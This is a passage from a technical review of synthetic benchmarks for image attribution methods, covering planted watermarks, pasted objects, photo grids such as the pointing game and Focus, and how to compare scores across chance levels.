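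The methods often identified a watermark's presence as evidence more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network tries to detect the watermark and predicts the other class if it detects none. LIME is also limited because it can hide a watermark but can't add one.

As a network's accuracy improves during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so the share should rise too. SHAP showed this clearly for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see.

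Another experiment raised r from 0.5 to 1, which made the birds themselves useful again. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how much credit the alteration should get. For a perfect network, the alteration's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 0.7 when r is 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r increased, as expected, but even SHAP didn't follow the predicted pattern for the other alterations.

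This last standard is less convincing than the accuracy argument. At r = 1, the formula gives the watermark at least half the credit even if the network ignores it, because the formula measures how well the watermark predicts the network's answers. AXE, the test without ground truth, had the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows directly from the Shapley calculation and leave open whether it is reasonable.

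### Edges, scale and blending

Cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another leaves traces. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light, shadows and colour tones, along with possible errors in scale and perspective. In BAM, an object can be far too large for the scene, such as a backpack that fills half a bedroom.

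Networks can exploit such traces. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) changed the brightness of faces in pictures and ran a deepfake detector on the results. When the altered area had a sharp border, the detector picked out the altered pictures almost perfectly at a brightness change of 10%. With a blurred border, it needed a change of 60% to do as well.

Every image in BAM's main dataset has a sharp border around the pasted object, so the border doesn't reveal the label. But the scene model can use the border to locate the object, which may make the object easier to ignore than a dog that was really in the room. In the datasets where only some scenes contain dogs, the border is a clue to the scene, so the network may not need to recognise the dog.

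A related objection from Zhou and colleagues is that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows there was a dog, so a network could use pixels just outside the object. This doesn't affect BAM's accuracy check on scenes, which uses the original scenes without holes, but the object model could get the dog's outline partly from the surrounding pixels, which the mask leaves out. They also object that BAM's checks use out-of-distribution images, so a drop in accuracy may not show what a network normally relies on. High accuracy on such images is easier to interpret, because the object model could hardly get 93% on grey backgrounds if it needed the scenes.

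Using a network that was not trained on composite images is riskier than using one that was. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) moved objects between COCO photographs and ran existing object detectors on the results. The detectors missed an elephant at many positions in a living room. In some of these pictures, they also stopped detecting a cup or misclassified a chair as a couch. BAM avoids much of this problem by training its models on composites.

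Blending a pasted object into the scene can make its border less obvious. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) created several copies of each composite that differed only in the type of blending, so that a detector could learn to ignore the blending. This raised average precision by 8 points over no blending. *BOOTPLACE* (2025) instead smoothed the borders with an image-generating model, which also added shadows.

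But blending can weaken the control that makes BAM useful. Some techniques adapt an object's colours to its surroundings. A dog in a green forest would then turn slightly green, so its pixels would contain information about the scene, and using them could help the scene model classify it correctly. Blending only a narrow border and excluding that border from the score would be safer.

Zhou and colleagues propose generating realistic evidence by inpainting, in which a model fills a region of an image with new content. Inpainting can also leave traces outside the region. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), one detector's accuracy on inpainted images fell from 94% to 55% after the original pixels outside the region were restored. Benchmark builders who use inpainting should therefore restore these pixels too, because a network could otherwise classify the images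 by traces far from the planted evidence.

Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps on ordinary photographs, but they argue that a method that fails this easier test will probably fail harder ones too. This argument is reasonable for a method such as Guided Backpropagation, which returns nearly the same map for different models. It is less convincing when the failure could come from a sharp border or a specially optimised dog, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

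### Planted marks that stand out

A watermark is usually more conspicuous than the features that distinguish two species of tern. This matters because *Feature salience* found that attribution methods highlighted a watermark whether or not it had been linked to a class. One group of networks was trained with the watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. These networks relied on the watermark, and their ROC-AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common in both classes. A missing watermark was also informative for them, but in images without one, the methods gave the same area only average attribution.

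Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reached a similar conclusion with X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on a mark, they added the mark to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. A network counted as relying on the mark if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if less than 10%. Attribution methods could find a text tag or a striped pattern when the researchers knew what to look for, but the methods sometimes also suggested that normal networks relied on these marks.

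Some results are more favourable. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to increasing numbers of training images in a task with zebras and horses. With watermarks on 25% of the images, the watermark ranked about second among twelve image segments by average attribution, although its effect on accuracy was only 3.6%. When the network relied on nothing else, the effect on accuracy reached 50%, but the average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. The rank therefore revealed reliance on the watermark while it was still slight, but barely distinguished slight reliance from total reliance.

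Zhou and colleagues' test would be stronger with a second network trained on watermarks unrelated to the label. A method should give the watermark much more attribution in the original network than in the second. They describe a similar control, a white border on randomly selected images, but their image experiments don't include it. BAM's model contrast already makes this kind of comparison.

### Alterations with no clear location

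Blur around the rim can cover most of a photograph. If it covers 80%, a random map gets an attribution share of 0.8, and even a perfect map can't get more than 1. A score that rewards resemblance to the whole mask can be too low for a correct map, because the network may recognise the blur from a few small patches. Adebayo and colleagues found background blur harder to detect than visible marks, but they compared maps with the mask by visual similarity. Some of their low scores may therefore come from maps that correctly marked only the patches the network used.

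A change to the whole image has no location, so *Feature salience* separated colour images into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much attribution the lightness channel received. In one dataset, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were brighter. The network relied heavily on this difference, and its ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for four of the five methods, attribution to lightness mainly followed the image's brightness, even in networks for which lightness was uninformative.

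*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a practical task. The signs that an image is synthetic are spread through its texture, and the attribution maps tested in the paper did poorly. The paper suggests testing a region's influence by replacing it with pixels from a paired source image, which avoids the grey gaps of ordinary occlusion. Zhou and colleagues' images would suit this check because the unaltered photographs exist. Researchers could restore the original pixels patch by patch and record how the network's output changes. They would also have to restore several patches at once, since one remaining patch of blur may be enough for the network to make the same prediction.

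## Arranging whole photographs in a grid

Researchers place several photographs side by side, show them to the network as one image, and use the attribution method to locate the evidence for one class. If the grid contains a cat, a car, a boat and a teapot, the evidence for "cat" should lie in the cat's cell, and attribution in the other three cells counts as error. Keeping each photograph intact avoids the traces that pasting in a dog or stamping on a watermark can leave, which a network may use by accident. The test also doesn't require anyone to outline the cat. The correct answer is known only if the other photographs contain no evidence for "cat", and most of the disagreement about grids concerns this assumption.

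### A digit and a meaningless pattern

Each image in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST dataset is a grid of two blocks, each 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square with two diagonals. Unlike the photograph tests, BlockMNIST requires training networks on the stacked images.

Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet18, each in two ways. Standard training uses unmodified images, while adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network, so that it learns to withstand them. All the networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged.

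Gradient marked both the digit and the pattern for the standard networks, but only the digit for the adversarially trained ones. Shah and colleagues call the marking of the pattern feature leakage, because the map marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this explanation, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always on top, and Gradient then marked only the digit. These networks' accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom, so they had learned its position too.

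A small example shows how leakage arises. Let each block be a single number. The block with the digit is +1 or −1, depending on the digit, and the other block is 0. A network can classify every image by adding the two numbers:

score = top + bottom

The slope is 1 for both blocks, wherever the digit is, so Gradient assigns them equal importance. Shah and colleagues proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer have a maximum-margin solution, the kind that training tends towards, whose gradient is equally large in every block that could hold the signal and zero in blocks that never hold it.

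Whether this is an error depends on what the map is for. A −1 in the empty block would change the score, so Gradient correctly shows the network's sensitivity. But the map would mislead a user who wants to know which part of this image led to the prediction. In the example, multiplying by the pixel value fixes the problem because the empty block is 0. This fix is unreliable in BlockMNIST itself, where the pattern consists of light strokes like those of the digit.

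Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also marked both blocks on the standard networks. For the ResNet18, LRP marked only the pattern on some images, which is surprising because LRP ranked first on CLEVR-XAI. Occlusion marks a patch only if covering it changes the output, so the pattern may have influenced the score too little to change the prediction. The output may also have changed because half a square is an unfamiliar input for these networks. Comparing the class scores with and without the whole pattern would show how much of the leakage reflects real influence.

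Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast between standard and adversarial training on ordinary photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on what remained. With standard ResNets on two photograph collections, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful when less than about 40% of the pixels remained. With adversarially trained networks, the largest-gradient pixels were more useful. Adversarial training doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing standard network, because it produces better maps by changing the network.

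### The grid pointing game

In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) applied the idea to ordinary images to evaluate CoDA-Nets, a type of network they had designed to be easy to explain. For each image, a CoDA-Net in effect multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a class score. Each product is that pixel's contribution to the score, and together the products form the network's built-in attribution map.

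The test has three steps:

1. Sort the images by the score the network gives to their correct class, and keep the highest. Böhle and colleagues kept 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet, two collections of small pictures.
2. Arrange images of different classes in a grid, here three by three.
3. For each class in the grid, divide the positive attribution in its own cell by the positive attribution in the whole grid.

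The score is the share of attribution that falls within the ground-truth region, which is a whole cell. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 1/9 on a three-by-three grid or 1/4 on a two-by-two grid.

The first step is needed because if the network barely reacts to a picture on its own, attribution will be weak everywhere and the score close to random. But this selection also limits the test to the network's easiest cases, whereas people often want explanations for predictions that are uncertain or wrong.

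The built-in maps scored higher than every other method on both collections. All the methods were tested on a CoDA-Net, which gave the built-in map an advantage over methods such as Grad-CAM that were designed for conventional networks. As with BagNet on FunnyBirds, the result supports using the network together with its own map. A setting that improved the maps' scores lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 93.6% to 93.2%.

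### Focus and networks that have never seen a grid

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use two-by-two mosaics in which two pictures belong to the target class and two to other classes. Their score, Focus, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target pictures:

Focus = positive attribution on the target pictures / positive attribution on the whole mosaic

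A uniform attribution map scores 0.5. The networks need no training on mosaics. They normally take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the mosaics are 448 by 448, so every object keeps its usual size. The networks can process the mosaics because they contain a pooling layer that accepts larger images.

Arias-Duart and colleagues prefer mosaics to tests that delete pixels because each cell is an unaltered picture like those the network was trained on, and only the borders between cells are new. They compared six methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets. LRP and Grad-CAM were consistently reliable, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced much the same map whichever class they were explaining.

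The arrangement of the cells also affects the score. For Grad-CAM on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the researchers tried all six ways of placing two cats in four cells, with 2,812 mosaics for each. Scores tended to be higher when the cats were next to each other, probably because Grad-CAM's blurry maps spill over borders. Two cats on a diagonal share four borders with dogs, while two neighbouring cats share only two. Focus places the images at random, which evens out this effect when comparing methods.

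Arias-Duart and colleagues also use Focus to look for biases in the network, which is hard to reconcile with using it to score attribution methods. If the map for "cat" marks part of a dog picture, they may conclude that the network has learned a bias, such as associating cats with a certain kind of sofa. Yet the same attribution lowers the method's score, even though it isn't a mistake by the method if it correctly reveals a bias. Replacing the dog picture with another that has no sofa would help to decide, since the network's score for "cat" should fall if the bias is real.

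### Counting negative attribution

Focus ignores negative attribution. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, include it by treating the map as a set of yes-or-no decisions about where the target class is:

| | On target pictures | On other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attribution | True positive | False positive |
| Negative attribution | False negative | True negative |

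Each of the four entries is the total size of the attribution in its category. The entries give the usual classifier scores. Precision equals Focus. Sensitivity is the fraction of attribution on the target pictures that is positive, and specificity is the fraction on the other pictures that is negative. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity.

Three invented maps show how these scores behave:

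| Map | True positive | False positive | False negative | True negative | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all positive, mostly on the target | 80 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Uniform and positive | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Random, both signs equally common | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

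The uniform map contains no information, but it has perfect sensitivity and a respectable F1 score. Any method that rarely returns negative values has this advantage, but also has low specificity.

Fresz and colleagues tested eight methods on 10,000 mosaics of ImageNet photographs, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. One method was the built-in explanation of B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain and also appeared in FunnyBirds. LIME had the highest mean precision on ResNet50 and Grad-CAM had the highest on VGG11, with B-cos, LRP and SHAP close behind. The order depended heavily on the network, since LIME was only fifth on VGG11.

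Like the first invented map, B-cos did well on precision, sensitivity and F1, but its specificity was close to 0 because it returned hardly any negative values. Integrated Gradients, much like the random map, stayed near 0.5 on most scores, which agrees with the Focus results. Even the best mean specificity on ResNet50 was below 0.6. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for these mosaics, with reservations about both.

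The low specificities may be weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because a picture of a car needn't count *against* "cat". If the car has no effect on the score for "cat", a correct map assigns it zero, and any leftover values would be as likely to be positive as negative. The same issue arose with Zhang and colleagues' hand-set network, where the other colours affected the winning colour's probability but not its score before softmax. Specificity is easier to interpret if the method explains the difference between two class scores, such as "cat" minus "car", because the car should then receive negative values.

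Fresz and colleagues also checked whether different mosaics lead to the same ranking of methods. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every mosaic gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Besides the general ImageNet mosaics, they made one set combining tabby cats with sports cars and another combining two similar dog breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The table gives alpha for the precision ranking of all eight methods.

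| Mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two mountain dog breeds | 0.25 | 0.14 |

On the dogs, precision was much lower and the ranking of methods was nearly arbitrary. Some methods also failed on the same mosaics. The scores of Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, had a rank correlation close to 1 on the dogs, whereas no two methods had a correlation above 0.54 on the cats and cars. The similarity between the breeds is a simpler explanation than a fault shared by related methods, though such a fault is possible. A Greater Swiss mountain dog looks so much like a Bernese mountain dog that its photograph contains real evidence for the Bernese class, and the maps may have been right to mark it.

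### When the neighbouring picture really matters

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) object that every picture in the grid pointing game, which Böhle and Schiele had helped to introduce, can affect the score for every class. This happens because a convolutional network for photographs typically scores every location for each class and then averages over the whole image. In one of the paper's examples, two dogs of different breeds occupy opposite corners of the grid. The network classifies each correctly on its own, but covering parts of the second dog changes the score for the first.

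Suppose the four cells contribute the following amounts to the score for "terrier":

| Cell | Contribution to "terrier" |
|---|---|
| Terrier | +12 |
| Spaniel | +4 |
| Car | −1 |
| Boat | −1 |

A map that shows these contributions exactly puts 12 of its 16 positive points on the terrier, so it scores 0.75. A map that leaves out the spaniel scores 1. The test gives the wrong map the higher score, which can also happen, for the same reason, when maps are scored against a box around a baseball bat.

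Rao and colleagues reduced the problem by using only pictures classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. But softmax confidence depends on the gaps between class scores, so a picture of a spaniel that scores 20 for "spaniel" and 10 for "terrier" is classified with near certainty and still contributes a good deal to the "terrier" score.

One remedy is to train the network on randomly paired pictures, so that the second picture can't help it predict the label. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. They paired pictures from the first group, such as an espresso, with pictures from the second, such as a baboon, and labelled each pair by the class of the first picture. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, Gradient and Guided Backpropagation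 marked both pictures before this training and only the espresso afterwards.

This design is sensible, but it loses the main convenience of grids, which is being able to test the network people actually use. The remaining 23% of errors may also include confusion between the groups. The network must identify which picture to ignore, so recognising the baboon could affect the result.

### Cutting the connections between cells

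Rao and colleagues instead keep the weights from ordinary training and change how information flows through the network. In their DiFull test (short for "fully disconnected"), each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately. Each cell then gets its own copy of the final classifier, which averages only over that cell. The other pictures have no path to that copy's output, so attribution outside the cell is certainly wrong. The design therefore guarantees part of the correct answer, as a hand-set network does.

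DiPart separates the cells only partially. The network processes the whole grid at once, and each cell again has its own classifier. Filters near a border cover pixels on both sides, so a neighbouring picture can influence the result there. How far this influence reaches depends on the network. When each location draws on a small area, DiPart and DiFull give very similar results.

In both tests, the top left and bottom right pictures belong to the same class. This catches methods that mark everything typical of a class, whether or not the network used it. In the ordinary pointing game, a second terrier would count as evidence for "terrier". In these tests, the second terrier is disconnected from the first terrier's classifier, so a correct map leaves it blank, except near the borders in DiPart, where it may have some influence.

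Grad-CAM can make this error because it gives each feature map one weight, averaged over the whole image. If a feature map responds to terrier ears and the top left classifier uses it, the weight is positive, and Grad-CAM applies it to the ears in the bottom right as well. If the responses were equally strong in both corners and absent elsewhere, a Grad-CAM map computed over the whole grid would score 0.5. Brandt and colleagues found the same flaw with their hand-built network.

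DiFull is easier than the pointing game for gradient-based methods, although Rao and colleagues call DiFull and DiPart stricter, both in their original paper and in its extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Where no path leads from a pixel to the output, the gradient is exactly zero, so Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation automatically get a perfect score. Guided Backpropagation performed poorly in SMERF and BAM. Passing DiFull is therefore very little evidence in favor of these methods, although failing it is strong evidence against a method.

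### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM scored well above Integrated Gradients on Focus. Rao and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair because the two methods usually explain different amounts of the network. Integrated Gradients traces the class score back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM traces it back only to the last convolutional layer. By that layer the network has already detected parts such as ears and wheels, so Grad-CAM explains only the short calculation that follows.

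To compare attribution methods fairly, Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layer and treated the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing. They tested the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of a VGG11 and a ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. When the methods were applied at the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

For a network such as ResNet18, it is possible to see why. Its last steps average each feature map over all N locations and add up the averages with fixed weights:

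class score = w₁ × (average of map 1) + w₂ × (average of map 2) + … + a constant

The gradient of this score is w₁/N everywhere on map 1, w₂/N everywhere on map 2, and so on. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its average gradient and adds the results. Gradient × Input, applied at this layer and summed over the maps, does the same calculation. Because the score is a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives the same values. Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero, but the pointing game ignores those anyway. The three methods therefore get identical scores on the ordinary grid.

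So Grad-CAM's lead in such comparisons may come largely from the layer it uses rather than from the method itself. Users may still prefer its maps, since they identify the right picture more reliably. But a location in the last layer can respond to distant pixels, possibly in the neighbouring cell, and Grad-CAM doesn't trace the response back to them.

Smoothing the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients after the calculation also raised their scores significantly, although the benefit depended on the network. Fresz and colleagues later observed that, without smoothing, these maps look mostly like noise that is somewhat stronger on the relevant pictures. Averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels positive and negative noise and leaves the difference between the cells.

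Average scores can hide occasional bad failures, which a grid's fixed layout can help reveal. Rao and colleagues sort a method's maps for the top left cell from best to worst and average them in bands, including one for the best 2% and one for the worst 2%. Most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but quite differently at the two extremes.

### A coarse question about an unusual image

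A grid tests only whether a method picks the right cell. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single bright pixel in that cell would get a perfect score. So would a map that fills the cell evenly, or one that marks only the background, such as the sofa beside a cat. This tolerance is useful when the network recognises the class by its background, because a map that correctly shows this doesn't lose points. But the score doesn't show whether the network used the background or the object.

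The large photographs in a mosaic also suit methods that produce coarse maps. In a mosaic of 448 by 448 pixels, the last feature maps of a ResNet have 14 by 14 cells, so each photograph covers 49 of them. In CLEVR-XAI, a small object covered less than the area of one cell. This difference probably explains much of why Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but did well on mosaics.

Each cell contains familiar material, as Arias-Duart and colleagues say, but a network trained on photographs of one main object has rarely processed four at once. The accuracies Fresz and colleagues report for the ImageNet mosaics show how much this can matter. The table divides the networks' top predictions into three groups, on the assumption that the first class in Fresz and colleagues' figures is the target.

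| Network | Target class | Another class in the mosaic | A class not in the mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62.6% | 8.7% | 28.7% |
| B-cos ResNet50 | 47.6% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| VGG11 | 34.5% | 9.2% | 56.3% |
| B-cos VGG11 | 40.0% | 26.5% | 33.5% |

On more than half the mosaics, VGG11 predicted a class that was in none of the four pictures. Some of these errors would also have occurred with the pictures shown separately, because Fresz and colleagues, unlike Böhle and colleagues, did not select confidently classified pictures. Others may be near misses, such as the wrong breed of dog. Even so, it is hard to say what a correct map for the target class should look like when the network makes errors this often. Reporting how often the network still recognises each picture inside the grid, and scoring those cases separately, would make the results easier to trust.

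### Grids and vision transformers

Researchers still use the pointing game to evaluate new methods. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used it in *DAVE* to evaluate a method for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them. The patches often give the gradients of these networks a grid-like texture. DAVE removes part of the gradient that changes sharply with tiny changes in the input, averages the rest over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

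Wróbel and colleagues made 500 two-by-two grids from confidently classified ImageNet photographs. A map that spread attribution evenly across the grid would score 25%. AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are versions of LRP for transformers, and LeGrad uses gradients of the weights that control how patches exchange information. Three of the networks were trained with labels. DINO learned from images without labels, and the researchers added a classifier afterwards.

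| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| LeGrad | 47.7% | 42.6% | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

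DAVE scores highest on all four networks, by a clear margin on the two DeiT models and a narrow one on the others. The older gradient-based methods score barely above chance.

Wróbel and colleagues also measured how much attribution falls inside hand-drawn boxes on single photographs. By that measure, LeGrad was second best on DINO, with 82.3%, but on the grids it got 29.0%, hardly better than a uniform map. It seems to find objects well without distinguishing the object in question from the others, a weakness that can't show up in photographs of one main object.

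On B-cos transformers, the built-in explanation again did not score highest. DAVE scored 84.0%, compared with 79.7% for the built-in explanation. On a version that begins with convolutional layers, the scores were 88.4% and 87.7%. These scores are far above those on the conventional transformers, but the networks are different. A B-cos network may respond less to the neighbouring pictures, which would raise the score of any accurate map.

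The paper describes the score in two ways. The main text describes it as a check of whether the brightest location is in the right region, while the appendix defines it as the share of positive attribution in that region. A map with its brightest pixel in the right cell but 70% of its positive attribution elsewhere would pass the first test but score only 30% on the second. The appendix's definition is probably the one that applies, because it is fuller and matches the original pointing game.

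Wróbel and colleagues used unaltered transformers, so the objection about neighbouring pictures applies in full. It may be stronger here, because patches in a transformer can use information from the entire grid from the first layer onwards. The table doesn't show whether a perfect map for ViT-B would score 100% or 70%. To estimate this, a researcher could keep the terrier in place, replace the spaniel with a series of pictures from unrelated classes, and record how the score for "terrier" changes. Every altered image would still be an ordinary grid, so this check would add no new kind of unfamiliar input.

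## Choosing an element and reading the scores

No single element can test everything people want from an attribution map, so researchers should choose one based on the claim they want to make about the method.

### Matching the element to the claim

| Claim about the method | Suitable element | What the test controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the right place | Simple shapes at random positions, with an equally conspicuous distractor | Outline, size, position and labelling rule | Which pixels of the shape the network uses; realistic texture |
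| It gets the sign right | Shapes that count for and against a class, in a network with known weights | The direction of each shape's influence | Whether trained networks behave the same way |
| It ranks the parts of an object | Objects with removable parts | The effect of each part on the tested network | Parts that can replace each other, unless the test removes them in every combination |
| It separates classes | A grid of photographs with the connections between cells cut | Which cells can affect which class score | Where in the photograph the evidence lies; the network in its normal form |
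| It reveals an artefact in the data | Photographs with a planted alteration and reassigned labels | How well the alteration and the original content predict the label | Artefacts that the network uses only slightly |
| It works on my own model | A grid of photographs that the model classifies confidently | The class of each photograph | Anything smaller than a cell; the influence of neighbouring photographs |

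Grids appear twice because cutting the connections changes the model, while an unaltered model may respond to the neighbouring photographs.

The element should also be about as large as the things users will look for. A radiologist who needs to find lesions covering less than 1% of a scan learns little from a test in which the target fills a quarter of the image.

A test result applies to a particular model as well as a method. In one experiment with tabular data, one feature, the context, reversed the effect of another. The random forests reversed the effect 82% of the time and the small neural networks 74%, but three other types of model almost always dropped it. A ground truth based on the reversal would have been wrong for those three, although they were trained on the same data. Anyone who reuses an element with a new model therefore has to check again what the model relies on.

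### How a lower score can be the better one

The chance level for attribution share depends on the size of the ground truth, so it varies widely between benchmarks. SMERF's large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, or 2.4%, while two cells of a two-by-two grid cover half the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for outlined objects in ordinary photographs at 18%.

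| Ground truth | Chance level | A share of 0.5 is ... | A perfect share is ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lesions on a brain scan | 0.6% | 86 times chance | 171 times chance |
| SMERF's large box | 2.4% | 20 times chance | 41 times chance |
| Both tetromino positions in XAI-TRIS | 12.5% | 4 times chance | 8 times chance |
| Outlined object in a photograph | 18% | 2.8 times chance | 5.6 times chance |
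| One cell of a two-by-two grid | 25% | 2 times chance | 4 times chance |
| Two cells of a two-by-two grid | 50% | exactly chance | 2 times chance |

The 0.5 threshold that Kim and colleagues use for SMERF would therefore be hard to reach for the lesions and useless for Focus, where two of the four pictures are targets.

If method A gets a share of 0.40 on SMERF's large box and method B gets 0.55 on a Focus mosaic, A has the lower score but distinguishes the evidence from the rest of the image far better. A puts 40% of its attribution on 100 pixels and spreads 60% over the other 3,996, so the average pixel in the box gets about 27 times as much as the average pixel outside it. B puts 55% on one half of the pixels and 45% on the other half, so the ratio is only 1.2.

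For a share s and a chance level c, this ratio is

contrast = s/(1 − s) × (1 − c)/c

Another common correction is (s − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a perfect one. A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.10, so both corrections favour A. But the two corrections can disagree. A third method with a share of 0.80 on one cell of a grid has a lower contrast than A (12 against 27) but a higher corrected share (0.73 against 0.38). Both corrections help identify scores that are barely above chance, but they don't put different benchmarks on a common scale.

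The highest achievable score varies too. Suppose Grad-CAM's grid has cells of 16 by 16 pixels, and SMERF's large box lies entirely within one of them. The box covers 100 of the cell's 256 pixels, so a map that evenly fills only that cell gets a share of 0.39 and fails. On a mosaic of large photographs, an equally coarse map could score close to 1.

Other scores have different chance levels. A map unrelated to the network gets about 0.5 on FunnyBirds' correctness score and about 0 on BAM's model contrast score. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) consider the raw scores of common metrics meaningless on their own and compare only the methods' ranks. Ranking avoids the problem of different scales, but a method can rank first while scoring no better than chance, so a table of ranks should also include the raw scores and a uniform map as a baseline.

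Small differences in rank also mean little. Nishankar and colleagues ranked eleven methods on each of eight networks and calculated that two average ranks must differ by 5.3 places, about half the scale, to count as statistically different.

### Why benchmarks name different winners

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also recorded which method performed best in each benchmark, where the paper named one. The papers clearly did not agree on a best method, although certain methods never came first. The reviewers had expected explanations built into a network to beat methods applied afterwards, but this did not happen on the photo mosaics of Fresz and colleagues. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the network's accuracy was too low for the mosaics to serve as a reliable ground truth.

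Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the benchmarks tested different methods. Of the 32 methods, 13 appeared in only one benchmark. Even the most widely tested, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, appeared in only 11 of the 16 benchmarks.

Other disagreements probably come from the elements or the scores. Grad-CAM's coarse maps, for instance, suit mosaics better than the small solids of CLEVR-XAI. Guided Backpropagation ranked first on the AIXI shapes, where the scores ignore signs, but did badly in BAM, which checks whether the map changes with the model. A user who knows which of these properties matters can choose between the two results.

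The metrics used on photographs also disagree with one another. Klein and colleagues compared 18 earlier studies, including BAM, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, and found that they reached contradictory conclusions about methods such as Grad-CAM. They then used 20 metrics to score 17 methods on photographs, medical images and 3D data. For the image datasets, they tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. Metrics meant to measure fidelity did so in only 44% of cases on average.

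On a ResNet50, the ranks that these fidelity metrics gave a method had an average standard deviation of 3.35. Random ranks for the fourteen applicable methods would give about 4.0. A synthetic benchmark therefore can't be dismissed just because it contradicts one of these metrics, since another might well agree with it.

### Do results carry over to realistic images?

Hesse and colleagues tried FunnyBirds with real background photographs and textured parts before settling on the cartoon look. They report that these additions left their analysis "largely unaffected" because the networks learned to ignore the distractions, but they give no figures. But in SMERF, attribution shares fell sharply when Kim and colleagues put the shapes on photographs of stadiums.

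One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that FunnyBirds scores whole parts while SMERF scores pixels. Take the invented bird map from earlier, and suppose a textured background makes the method spread half of its attribution evenly over the whole image. If the wings cover 4% of the image, the tail 3%, the beak and feet 1% each and the eyes 0.5%, the map changes as follows:

| Part | Attribution before | Attribution after |
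|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.35 | 0.180 |
| Wings | 0.30 | 0.170 |
| Tail | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| Eyes | 0.04 | 0.023 |
| Feet | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| All five parts | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The share on the five parts drops from 0.84 to below 0.5, but the parts stay in the same order, so the correctness score doesn't change. FunnyBirds could therefore miss a haze that SMERF would penalise heavily. Which scoring is better depends on the claim, since the haze matters little for ranking parts but a lot for finding a small lesion.

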